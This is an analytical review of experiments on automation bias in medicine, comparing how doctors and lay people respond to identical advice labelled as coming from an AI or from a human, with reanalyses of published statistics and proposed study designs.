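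The study also had no group without advice, so we can't tell whether the flawed advice did net harm. If physicians would have scored 70% on these cases without advice, the flawed advice raised their average slightly, and the groups differed because one got the full benefit of advice and the other got little of it. If they would have scored 80% without advice, the flawed advice lowered their average substantially.

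*Augmentation or erosion?* criticises the trial for having no untrained group, so the trial can't show whether the AI course protected anyone. The paper doesn't list the lack of a human adviser as a weakness, although it says elsewhere that this kind of over-reliance is not specific to machines.

A study with four groups would show whether the effect is specific to AI. Physicians would receive either flawed or error-free advice, attributed to either ChatGPT or a consultant, with the same wording for both sources. The effect would be specific to AI if errors lowered physicians' scores clearly more under ChatGPT's name, for example by 14 points compared with 5. Researchers would also have to record how often physicians opened the advice. If physicians opened ChatGPT's note in 70% of cases and the consultant's in 95%, the consultant's errors might lower scores more simply because they were read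 more often.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of a behavioural nudge with 72 AI-trained physicians. The nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented, is meant to match physicians' scrutiny to the accuracy of the model's advice. If such a nudge works, it would make sense to try it on notes from colleagues as well.

### How often doctors would have made the AI's mistake anyway

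A doctor whose wrong diagnosis matches the AI's wrong diagnosis may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to count these coincidences. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them, but the study randomized whether the physician could see its suggestions.

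The researchers then looked at the consultations in which the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong. Physicians' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 55.8% of these consultations when they could see it and in 38.8% when it was hidden. Without the hidden condition, physicians would have appeared to adopt the AI's mistake more than half the time. The difference between the two conditions was 17 points, and even that could be due to chance (P = .09). The odds ratio was 2.08 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19), so the data are compatible with both no effect and a large one.

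The coincidence may arise partly because the assistant's only input was the conversation, and the physician chose the questions. A physician who suspected a chest infection would ask about coughing and fever, and the answers might lead the assistant to the same wrong conclusion.

We can't subtract 38.8% from the other studies' results. Cusacovich and colleagues did not plant errors, and an AI's natural mistakes probably occur on cases that also confuse doctors. A researcher, by contrast, may invent an error that few doctors would make alone. The coincidence rate in the mammography experiment could therefore have been much lower, but nobody can say how low without unaided readings.

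Physicians in the hidden condition received no advice, so the 17-point difference combines the effect of the suggestions with the effect of their AI label. To isolate the label's effect, a study would need a third group of physicians who saw the same suggestions at the same moments, apparently typed by a colleague who was listening in. If matches with the wrong suggestion fell back towards 39% in that group, most of the effect would depend on the physicians' belief that the suggestions came from an AI.

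### Doctors who stopped the AI

AI-only studies can also suggest that doctors resist bad advice well, and that conclusion has the same gap. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI's doses and could revise their own.

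Finally, the doctors said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to administer it. The researchers had invented all the AI doses. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The first recommendation each doctor saw was always safe. The briefing described the AI as validated on past data but never evaluated prospectively.

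Doctors stopped the unsafe recommendations in 83% of cases and the safe ones in 29%. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. These doctors could clearly tell most of the dangerous doses from the acceptable ones.

Differences between the studies could explain this without intensive care doctors being less gullible than radiologists. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the doctors had already committed to a dose of their own. The mammography readers saw a suggestion without first recording an answer, and a wrong BI-RADS category may look reasonable.

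The doses doctors prescribed were less reassuring than their stopping decisions. Doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of the 228 cases, and Festor and colleagues found that the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. So a doctor may refuse a dose as dangerous and still move some way towards it. This would fit anchoring, which doesn't depend on the source. The doctors most influenced by the unsafe doses also tended to ask for senior help, so some may have moved because they were already unsure.

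Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors are relevant to the definition of automation bias as a failure to check. These doctors looked at the AI screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe, but they did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient more often. But they had already examined all three before the AI's doses appeared, so they may not have needed to look again.

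The 83% may not reflect special vigilance towards AI, nor the 29% algorithm aversion. The doctors' own first doses varied widely even when they had identical information, and many might also have objected to a colleague's reasonable dose. Festor and colleagues discuss the limits of the simulation, the unusual dosing task and their small convenience sample, but not the lack of a human source.

Doctors in the missing group would see the same doses recommended by a named intensive care consultant and say whether they would stop the nurse from giving them. If doctors over-relied on AI specifically, they would stop fewer unsafe doses under the AI's name than under the consultant's, without a similar drop for safe doses. General suspicion of AI would lead them to stop more doses of both kinds. Adding 38 doctors would make it possible to detect only a large difference, roughly 17 percentage points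 in the stopping rate for unsafe doses, even if each doctor's two decisions were treated as independent.

The study did include human advice, from a nurse. In one of the two unsafe cases, she made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind after the doctor had decided whether to stop the AI. About 95% of decisions stayed the same, though two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe dose agreed to let it go ahead. Doctors changed a prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's advice, but the gap between that figure and the 5% who changed their decision after hearing the nurse doesn't show that an AI influences doctors far more than a nurse does. The nurse was arguing about a dose that the AI had recommended, and she spoke only after the doctor had taken a position. Reversing a decision about a dangerous dose is also a much bigger step than adjusting a prescription.

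### A false classification, with and without the word "AI"

One pair of studies comes closer to a comparison by source, although the researchers did not design it as one. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether that patient had recovered.

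The classification was false. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their class. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each class on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally for all | Drug works for nobody |
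|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both classes | 50 | 0 |

The physicians acted on the false classification and still believed it after 60 outcomes. This is stronger evidence than if they had followed a single wrong suggestion, because they had enough information to discover the error.

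But their own decisions made the error hard to see. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. The second group did worse only because fewer of its patients received a drug that worked. A physician who counted recoveries without separating treated from untreated patients would conclude that the classification was right.

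In the second experiment, recoveries were equally common in both classes, but physicians would see about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after treatment and only about 8 of the others. Vinas and colleagues explain that people tend to see a cause where treatment and recovery often occur together. This explanation doesn't require an AI, so a false classification from a textbook could produce the same pattern, provided that physicians believed it at first.

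The physicians' opinions of AI also explain little. In the first experiment, those who rated the AI as more reliable did not treat the two classes any more differently than the others did. A favourable general attitude to AI showed no significant link either (P = .073). These results are some evidence, though not strong, against belief in AI having driven the effect, because 105 people may be too few to reveal a modest link and the physicians rated the AI only after the task.

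Vinas and colleagues published a similar pair of experiments with anonymous internet users in 2025. Those participants also gave more of the drug to the supposedly sensitive patients and judged it more effective for them, although outcomes did not differ. The researchers say they made two changes for the 2026 version, recruiting physicians and explicitly describing the classification as AI-based.

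The effect appeared even when the researchers did not stress AI, which hints that classification itself influences people. People told that a patient is "highly sensitive" may act on that information no matter who or what is said to have classified the patient.

The comparison is only a hint because the participants and the description both changed, and the two changes could have cancelled out. As an invented example, suppose lay people show a 35-point gap in how they treat the two classes when nobody stresses AI. Physicians might learn better from outcomes and show a gap of only 20 points with the same description. If the word "AI" added 15 points, physicians with an AI classification would also show a 35-point gap, and the matching results would hide a large label effect. Some lay participants may also have assumed that a computer produced the classification.

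For the same reason, the 2026 paper overstates its evidence when it concludes that physicians had the same tendency to rely on AI recommendations as other people. Those other people had seen a classification that the researchers had not explicitly presented as an AI's.

Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians might have weighed the outcomes more seriously if the AI had been labelled as experimental. Testing this would compare two descriptions of an AI, and their discussion of limitations does not propose a version of the study without an AI. They also accept that deferring to a classification may be sensible when the disease and the drug are both unfamiliar, so the results can't fully separate bias from reasonable caution.

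The task runs online and works the same way whoever made the classification, so the missing comparison groups would be fairly easy to add. Physicians could see the same classes attributed to an AI, a panel of specialists, an established risk score or nobody. In the first experiment, the treatment rates differed by about 34 percentage points. If that gap shrank to 15 points under each of the other descriptions, the AI label would account for more than half of the original gap. If it stayed at 34 even with no source named, warning physicians about AI would probably do little to stop them undertreating patients wrongly classed as having low sensitivity.

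## Experiments that put an AI or a human label on the same advice

Gaube and colleagues ran two experiments in which practising physicians received identical advice on chest X-rays, credited to either an AI or a radiologist. The AI-only studies had no group that was told the advice came from a human. Both experiments used the same set of X-rays, but only the first, published in 2021, included wrong advice.

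### Eight X-rays, two with wrong advice

For the 2021 experiment, the researchers emailed staff and residents at hospitals in the United States and Canada. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training than radiologists in reading them. Each physician worked through eight cases online, with a short patient history for each and a viewer that could enlarge the image and adjust its contrast. Each physician saw the same label, AI or human, on the advice in all eight cases, because physicians who saw both labels might have adjusted their ratings to match their opinions of AI.

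Two of the eight recommendations, chosen at random for each physician, were wrong. Each came with written findings that supported the wrong diagnosis, and six other radiologists had checked that the advice was plausible. Because the findings matched the diagnosis, a physician could catch the error only by looking at the X-ray.

Physicians were much less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, whether the advice was labeled as AI or human. The difference was about 40 percentage points for radiologists and about 38 for the other physicians. No physicians worked without advice, so these figures don't show how much wrong advice lowered their accuracy compared with working unaided.

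Errors in the advice were much harder to catch on some images than on others. Physicians were much more accurate with correct advice than with incorrect advice in two cases designed around known blind spots, the area behind the heart and the tips of the lungs. In another case, they did fairly well with either. Physicians were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones, so some who accepted bad advice seem to have doubted it.

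Gaube and colleagues also counted the physicians who accepted both wrong recommendations, whom they called susceptible, and those who rejected both. The table compares these shares with the shares expected if every physician in a group had the same chance of accepting each wrong recommendation. That chance is about 50% for radiologists and 62% for the others.

| Wrong recommendations accepted | Radiologists | Expected if all were alike | Other physicians | Expected if all were alike |
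|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.3% | 25.4% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| One | 44.2% | 50.0% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| Both | 27.5% | 24.6% | 41.7% | 38.7% |

The observed shares are close to the expected ones. Physicians who "always followed wrong advice" did so only twice, and many would do that by chance even if nobody was unusually gullible. Individual differences may still exist, but two decisions per person are too few to identify the physicians who need protecting. None of the measured traits, including attitudes to AI and years of practice, significantly predicted susceptibility.

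Radiologists rated the quality of the advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The other physicians rated it about a fifth of a point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rating averaged four answers on seven-point scales: how much the physicians agreed with the findings, how useful they found them, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. The label had no statistically significant effect on diagnoses in either group.

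*Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the research team's own summary for a general scientific audience, reports "a significant risk of over-reliance" in a study of how doctors trust AI advice. It also says that physicians were susceptible to incorrect advice regardless of its source, which describes the evidence better. The physicians over-relied on advice in that they followed it when it was wrong, but the experiment gave no clear sign that they did so because it came from an AI. The summary still gives a practical reason to focus on AI, which is that designers can change how an AI presents its advice, whereas nobody can regulate what physicians tell one another.

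### How large a label effect could have gone unnoticed

Gaube and colleagues wrote that the source of the advice "did not affect participants' performance". Their non-significant result supports only the weaker claim that the experiment did not detect an effect. The intervals around the estimates would show how large an undetected effect could be.

The statistical model reports the label effect as a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. Raising e (about 2.718) to that coefficient gives an odds ratio, where 1 means that the label made no difference. For the 95% interval, we add and subtract 1.96 standard errors before converting. For radiologists, whose coefficient was 0.32 with a standard error of 0.24:

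Coefficient: 0.32 ± 1.96 × 0.24 = −0.15 to 0.79

Odds ratio: e^0.32 = 1.38, with an interval from e^−0.15 = 0.86 to e^0.79 = 2.20

For the other physicians, a coefficient of 0.31 (standard error 0.18) gives an odds ratio of 1.36 (0.96 to 1.94). Both intervals include 1 but extend to about 2, which would be a substantial effect.

The researchers do not report how they coded the variables, which determines the direction of these ratios. In the model of quality ratings, the signs fit a coding in which wrong advice and the human label each count as 1, because wrong advice has a negative coefficient and the researchers report that physicians rated it lower. In the model of diagnoses, the coefficient for advice accuracy is positive. Either the researchers reversed the coding, so that right advice counts as 1, or they kept it and modelled the odds of an incorrect diagnosis.

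The choice matters because the model also contains an interaction between label and accuracy. With this kind of coding, the label coefficient gives the label's effect only for the type of advice coded as 0. The figures 0.32 and 0.31 therefore describe the label's effect after wrong advice if the researchers reversed the coding, or after right advice if they modelled errors.

The standard errors suggest that the second reading is correct. The 127 non-radiologists made 254 decisions after wrong advice. The estimate from these decisions would be most precise if they split evenly between the labels and between right and wrong answers, and even then its standard error would be about √(4/127 + 4/127) = 0.25. The reported standard error is 0.18, which is too small for a comparison based on wrong advice alone but about right for one based on the 762 decisions made after right advice.

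On that reading, adding the interaction coefficients (−0.29 for radiologists and −0.51 for the others) gives the label's effect after wrong advice. The table's figures are correct only if the human label still counts as 1. The intervals in its second row are approximate.

| Odds of a wrong diagnosis under the radiologist's name, relative to the AI's | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
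| After right advice | 1.38 (0.86 to 2.20) | 1.36 (0.96 to 1.94) |
| After wrong advice | 1.03 (0.64 to 1.65) | 0.82 (0.50 to 1.34) |

The second row shows the results relevant to over-reliance. Radiologists accepted about half the wrong recommendations, and at that rate the interval is consistent with the AI label having raised or lowered acceptance by up to roughly 12 percentage points. For the other physicians, the AI label could have raised acceptance of wrong advice by as much as 16 points or lowered it by up to about 7.

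The experiment makes it unlikely that the label effect is as large as the 24 points invented earlier for Hospital B. It can't distinguish Hospital A's 4 points from zero or from 10. If the other reading of the coding is correct, the first row describes wrong advice, and the label effect could be even larger. Gaube and colleagues have published their data and analysis files, so anyone who needs to confirm the direction can rerun the model.

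A difference of 10 percentage points would matter to a hospital, because for every 1,000 patients whose doctors received wrong advice, the label would cause 100 more wrong diagnoses. Still, the best guess from this experiment is that "pneumonia, right lower lobe" would have misled the X-ray doctor about as often under Dr Johnson's name.

### Right advice only, with and without arrows

The later experiment by Gaube and colleagues, published in 2023, tested two features of the advice. The first was the label, which used the same descriptions of CHEST-AI and Dr Johnson as before. The second was whether the X-ray had arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. Each physician saw four cases with arrows and four without. The experiment does not show that doctors trust AI more than radiologists.

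The researchers dropped two cases from the analysis. One X-ray was normal and had nothing for arrows to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another. The main model used 222 physicians' diagnoses of the remaining six cases. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.10 times as high when the advice was labeled as AI as when it was labeled as a radiologist's (95% interval 1.22 to 3.59).

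The label's odds ratio of 2.10 applies only to advice without arrows. The model includes an interaction between label and arrows with an odds ratio of 0.57, so the label's odds ratio for advice with arrows is 2.10 × 0.57 = 1.20. The model's coefficients can be turned into percentages for a newly qualified physician who is not a radiologist, has average attitudes and is reading a typical case.

| Chance of a correct diagnosis | Radiologist's name | AI's name |
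|---|---|---|
| Without arrows | 85% | 92% |
| With arrows | 93% | 94% |

The label added about 7 points without arrows and 1 point with them. Perhaps physicians relied less on the source's reputation when arrows showed them where to look, or perhaps there was little room left for improvement. The interaction could also be due to chance, since its interval runs from 0.27 to 1.20. If the label effect is the same with and without arrows, the best single estimate is an odds ratio of about 1.6, well below 2.10.

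The results look weaker in simple averages. Accuracy under the AI label was about 4 percentage points higher among the non-radiologists and 3 points higher among the radiologists, and neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had planned to recruit 128 physicians for each group but recruited 117 non-radiologists and 106 radiologists.

Because all the advice was correct, the study can measure how the label affected agreement with correct advice, but not over-reliance in the sense of following wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues argue that their participants would probably have accepted wrong advice too, because participants in the first experiment often did, and the two groups agreed with correct advice at similar rates (P = .09 for the difference). This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't tell us whether the AI label would have made wrong advice more persuasive. A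 label can lead a physician to accept correct advice more often by making her more trusting, or by making her look harder at the image and see that the advice is right.

The 2023 quality ratings are also confusing. According to the article's abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the model's estimate of the difference is 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.25. Radiologists did report more confidence in their own diagnosis when the advice was labeled as AI, by about a third of a point. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may assume an AI examines an image differently from a person, which would make its agreement a more valuable second check.

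The two experiments may be more consistent than they seem. On the likelier reading of the 2021 coefficients, physicians in that experiment also agreed somewhat more readily with correct advice when it was labeled as AI, with odds ratios near 1.4. That would fit a small general increase in agreement with AI-labeled advice, but the 2021 estimates for wrong advice are too imprecise to show whether physicians agreed with it more readily too.

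Both experiments predate the routine use of chatbots. A PubMed search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that gave clinicians identical advice under an AI label and a human label, although a single search can miss studies. The closest study is *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, but the psychologists and psychotherapists in it guessed the source instead of being told it.

### Members of the public

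Label experiments with the public are more recent and often larger. They can't show how radiologists respond to advice about a scan, because the public has less knowledge to check the advice against. They do show what a label can change besides agreement with the advice.

In the fracture experiments by van Maanen and colleagues, the advice was right about two times in three. In the first experiment, people took longer over the AI's advice than over advice from fellow participants, but they accepted wrong advice about equally often from both.

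The second experiment labeled the advice as coming from either radiologists or an AI. When an image showed no fracture and the advice correctly said so, people accepted it 92% of the time under the radiologist label and 88% under the AI label. There was no clear difference for images with a fracture. People again responded faster to advice labeled as human, this time by 47 milliseconds.

Van Maanen and colleagues conclude that people set a higher threshold of evidence for AI advice. Their model supports this fairly well in the first experiment, where the probability that the threshold was higher for AI advice ranged from 82% to 99%, depending on whether the advice was right and whether the person accepted it. In the second experiment, the probability ranged from 31% to 83%, where 50% would mean that a higher threshold was as likely as a lower one. The slower responses replicated, but the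 evidence that a higher threshold explains them is weaker.

The model also shows that people tended to agree with advice regardless of who gave it. This tendency was between 5 and 30 times as large as their extra caution towards AI. Agreeing by default was partly sensible because most of the advice in the task was right. Still, the result suggests that anyone worried about people accepting bad advice should worry more about the presence of the advice than about its AI label.

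A label can also lower people's ratings of a text without making it seem harder to understand. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports two experiments, with 1,050 participants from many countries and 1,230 from the United Kingdom. Everyone read the same four exchanges, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers, and a physician had edited and checked them. The two labels that mentioned AI lowered ratings of reliability and empathy, but not of how easy the answers were to understand. In the second experiment, participants who saw these labels also said they would be less willing to follow the advice.

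Telling readers that a doctor had been involved, using the true label "human + AI", did not raise reliability ratings above those for "AI" alone. These results are evidence against the assumption, sometimes made by hospitals, that a physician's signature on an AI's answer will reassure patients.

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a 2026 survey experiment, participants found health advice more credible and more worth taking when it came from a nurse than from either of two AI sources. But the source mattered less than whether the advice seemed intuitive. Participants doubted counterintuitive recommendations from all three sources, especially when the risk was high. This could be a problem for any decision aid, since advice that only confirms what people already think adds little.

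A human comparison can also change how researchers explain an error. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. The first experiment found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. In the second, participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again the source made no significant difference. This suggests that participants accepted the prediction because it matched a stereotype. Without the human comparison, the result might have been mistaken for automation bias.

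### Varying the text as well as the label

Clinical studies could adapt the design of the financial advice experiment by Kapadia and colleagues, which varied writing style and source label separately. *Trustworthy FinAInce* and *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* have the same authors, number of participants and eight scenarios, so they appear to report the same experiment, and their agreement does not count as a replication.

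The researchers wrote the planner and forum versions by hand from ChatGPT's answers to eight money problems. Three checkers who did not know the intended styles identified them correctly in about 92% of their judgements and agreed that the rewriting preserved the recommendation and key facts. However, they flagged possibly important extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly in the forum versions, which included personal stories. In a clinical version of the experiment, such additions could ruin the comparison, because a remark about a similar patient last month adds evidence as well as changing the style.

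In this experiment, the AI label had no significant effect compared with no label on how readers judged the message, its safety, its treatment of risk or the knowledge of its source. Readers distinguished between the writing styles most clearly when the text carried an AI label, which may have prompted them to read more critically. The slower responses that van Maanen and colleagues found could have a similar cause. But this part of the financial analysis was exploratory, and the researchers say it should not count as confirmed.

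Kapadia and colleagues wrote the expert and forum texts themselves, so their study varied style but not true origin. A clinical study could vary origin by collecting notes written by a language model and by consultants on the same cases, including some where both reached the same wrong diagnosis. Some doctors would see each note under its true label and the rest would see it under the other label, and the researchers would explain the deception afterwards. The table shows invented results for the notes with the wrong diagnosis.

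| Doctors who accept the wrong diagnosis | Labelled as AI | Labelled as a consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 52% | 48% |
| Written by a consultant | 40% | 36% |

A study that used only true labels would find doctors 16 points more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis from the AI (52% versus 36%). The full design shows that 4 of those points come from the label and 12 from the text. Warning these doctors about AI would do little, and changing how the model writes would help more.

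The label's effect may depend on the text. Suppose that the consultant's text misled 36% of doctors under the consultant's name but 50% under the AI's. The label would then matter much more for the consultant's text than for the model's, and the average of its two effects would be accurate for neither text. Most existing experiments use a single text for both labels, so they cannot detect such a difference.

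A clinical version should also record the diagnosis or prescription that each doctor actually enters, not just ratings and intentions.

### What people say about a source and what they do

The radiologists in the 2021 experiment showed an aversion to AI in their ratings, but the experiment did not detect one in their diagnoses. Algorithm aversion concerns the weight people give to advice, so the ratings alone don't establish it.

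Part of the gap may arise because two of the four items in the quality rating asked about the source of the advice, not the finding on the screen. A radiologist who dislikes consulting software could give CHEST-AI a low mark for future use and still think it was right about this patient. Gaube and colleagues also suggest that the rating difference may have been too small to change a decision, or that physicians may have given the answers they thought were socially acceptable.

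Another possibility is that decisions are a less sensitive measure than ratings, since a seven-point scale can register a slight loss of enthusiasm that is too small to change a yes-or-no decision. But a rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The half-point drop in ratings was about 0.4 standard deviations. If the AI label had reduced radiologists' willingness to accept a diagnosis by the same amount, they would have accepted wrong advice about 17 percentage points less often under that label. On the likelier reading of the model, the data are consistent with a reduction of at most about 12 points.

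The British participants in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. They said they were less willing to follow the AI's advice, but the label made no significant difference to whether they saved a link, offered at the end, to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19.3% saved it when the service supposedly connected users with a doctor, 18.5% when it was an AI chatbot and 22.9% when a doctor reviewed the chatbot's answers. The link was fictitious, but participants did not know that when they decided.

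If the label had affected saving as strongly as it affected stated willingness, roughly 12% would have saved the chatbot's link, which is hard to reconcile with the observed 18.5%. However, someone might save the link out of curiosity and still intend to ignore the chatbot's advice about a colonoscopy.

People also change their preferences once they see advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used moral dilemmas from a New York Times column. The advice came from the columnist, who is a professor of philosophy and law, and from GPT-4, which the researchers had given one of his replies as a style example. Each of the 642 participants saw five dilemmas under one of three conditions.

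| What participants saw | Preferred the human |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

The difference between the last two rows, about 7 percentage points, is the effect of naming the sources. The 19-point drop between the first two is harder to interpret because the question also changed. Participants who saw only the dilemma said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. A person might prefer to talk to a human and still find the AI's advice more useful. The human and AI advice were also different texts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the label as Gaube and colleagues' experiment did.

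The same gap could mislead a hospital that surveys its doctors before introducing an AI tool. If most say they trust it less than a colleague, the hospital may conclude that they will check its output carefully. But the radiologists in 2021 rated the AI lower than Dr Johnson and, on the likelier reading of the results, still accepted its wrong diagnoses about as often as his.

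## Comparisons with advice from real colleagues

Dr Johnson was a fictional colleague, but other studies compare an AI's real output with what real clinicians said or did about similar patients. This comparison suits a breast screening programme that wants to replace one of its two readers with software, because the software and a radiologist would pick out partly different groups of women.

When the advice is genuine, its content and format change along with its source, so their effects are confounded. If doctors respond more to the AI, the reason may be that it is an AI, that its advice was further from what they had in mind, or that a single number is easier to copy than a chart.

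### Doses from other doctors and doses from an AI

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) compared an AI with human peers. The same team later tested whether doctors would stop an AI's unsafe doses. For the 2023 study, they recruited 86 intensive care doctors. Each worked through 16 patients with sepsis on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The study used 24 patient cases, and each doctor met all four arms of the experiment on different patients.

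In the baseline arm, doctors saw only the patient's data. In the peer arm, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed for similar patients, according to records from Boston hospitals between 2001 and 2012. In the AI arm, they saw the doses suggested by the AI Clinician, a program trained on the same records. The fourth arm added an explanation listing the five patient features that contributed most to the suggestion.

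The researchers then measured how far the doses in each arm differed from the baseline doses for the same patients. They counted a change of 50 ml/h as 50 whether the dose went up or down.

| Advice | Fluid shift, ml/h (standard deviation) | p | Vasopressor shift, mcg/kg/min (standard deviation) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers' doses | 70 (86) | 0.872 | 0.04 (0.06) | 0.201 |
| AI dose | 90 (83) | 0.002 | 0.05 (0.09) | 0.010 |
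| AI dose with explanation | 85 (60) | 0.007 | 0.05 (0.09) | 0.002 |

The abstract summarises this as a strong influence on prescriptions, "significantly for AI, not so for peers". Each p-value compares one kind of advice with no advice, and none compares the AI with the peers, so these tests don't show that the AI moved doctors more than their peers did. One difference can pass a significance test and another fail it even when the two aren't reliably different from each other.

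The peer result for fluid is also odd. An average shift of 70 ml/h with a standard deviation of 86 would be about four standard errors from zero even if only the 24 patients counted as separate observations, so a test against zero could not have given p = 0.872. The article doesn't specify what the test compared. If it compared doses, increases for some patients could have cancelled decreases for others. For example, if peers' doses raised half the prescriptions by 70 ml/h and lowered the rest by the same amount, the average dose would not change. If the test compared the shifts with the ordinary disagreement among doctors in the baseline arm, the peers' doses may have had little effect. Two groups of unaided doctors would also differ in their average doses, so part of every shift in the table is noise.

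The fluid shifts for the AI and the peers differed by 20 ml/h. If the standard deviations describe variation between the 24 patients, a rough 95% interval for that difference is −28 to 68 ml/h. If they describe individual prescriptions, perhaps 258 in each arm, the interval is about 5 to 35 ml/h, but that assumes each doctor's repeated decisions are independent. For the vasopressor, the figures of 0.04 and 0.05 are rounded, so the true difference could be almost zero. Nagendran and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can test these differences directly.

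Even a clear difference between the effects of AI and peer advice wouldn't show that doctors cared who was advising them. Nagendran and colleagues call their peer suggestions "not directly comparable" when discussing Gaube's label experiments, because the suggestions were genuine and so differed in size from the AI's. They still say that the AI was a more influential source of advice than peers, which seems too strong given that caveat.

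The choice of patients probably widened the difference in size. The researchers chose 12 of the 24 cases to cover both agreement and disagreement between the AI and past practice. The AI's fluid dose was unlike what doctors had given in six of the 12, and its vasopressor dose was unlike theirs in six. If the participants' habits resembled those of the Boston doctors, following the AI often required a larger change in dose.

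The format of the advice also differed. Doctors in the peer arm saw a violin plot, which is widest at the doses prescribed most often, while those in the AI arm read a single dose in plain text. A doctor who had planned to give 150 ml/h might see that dose well inside the plot and find no reason to change it, whereas a recommendation of 250 ml/h would give the same doctor a specific dose to move towards. To separate the effect of format from that of source, the researchers could have given the peers' typical dose as a single number or shown a range around the AI's dose.

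The comparison between the two AI arms doesn't have these problems, because the suggested dose was the same with and without the explanation. The shifts in these two arms were nearly equal, which is fair evidence that this simple kind of explanation added little.

### Dividing the shift by the distance to the advice

Researchers can partly correct for differences in the size of the advice by calculating the weight of advice for each patient, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advised dose that doctors covered. Because these doctors never gave a first estimate, researchers use the baseline group's average instead.

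The article doesn't report the distances, so the ones below are invented. Only the shifts of 70 and 90 ml/h are real, and the example assumes that all movement was towards the advice.

| Distance to peers' typical dose | Distance to AI's dose | Share covered, peers | Share covered, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ml/h | 140 ml/h | 50% | 64% |
| 140 ml/h | 180 ml/h | 50% | 50% |
| 140 ml/h | 225 ml/h | 50% | 40% |

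The AI was more persuasive than peers only if its fluid doses were, on average, less than about 1.29 (90/70) times as far from the baseline as the peers' doses. If they were farther than that, the same results would mean that doctors gave more weight to their peers. For the vasopressor, the limit is about 1.25, though rounding could change this figure considerably.

A real analysis would have to calculate the ratio of shift to distance for each patient and keep the sign, because the published shifts also include movement away from the advice. It would also have to reduce the peers' plot to one number, such as its median. Because the ratio is unstable at short distances, plotting shift against distance for all patients and comparing the slopes for the AI and the peers would be safer. Distance may also affect persuasion itself, since a doctor may go halfway towards a moderately higher dose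 but dismiss an enormous one. The fairest comparison would therefore use patients for whom the AI and the peers recommended about the same dose. This would be close to a label experiment, except that the two kinds of advice would still differ in format.

In the published analysis, doctors' doses became more varied when the advice was above the baseline and less varied when it was below. This happened in all three arms with advice, which suggests that the effect did not depend on who gave the advice.

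### Mammograms flagged by software and by radiologists

The largest comparison of this kind comes from routine screening in Stockholm. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reported the main results of ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI product made by Lunit, which partly funded the trial, each read every mammogram without access to the other readings. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed the images and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. They could see the software's score and its outline of the suspicious area.

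The main result is the useful one for a hospital, which can apply it without knowing what the panel thought of AI. One radiologist plus the software would have sent 21% more women to the panel than two radiologists, but the panel would have recalled 4% fewer, and screening would have found 261 cancers instead of 250.

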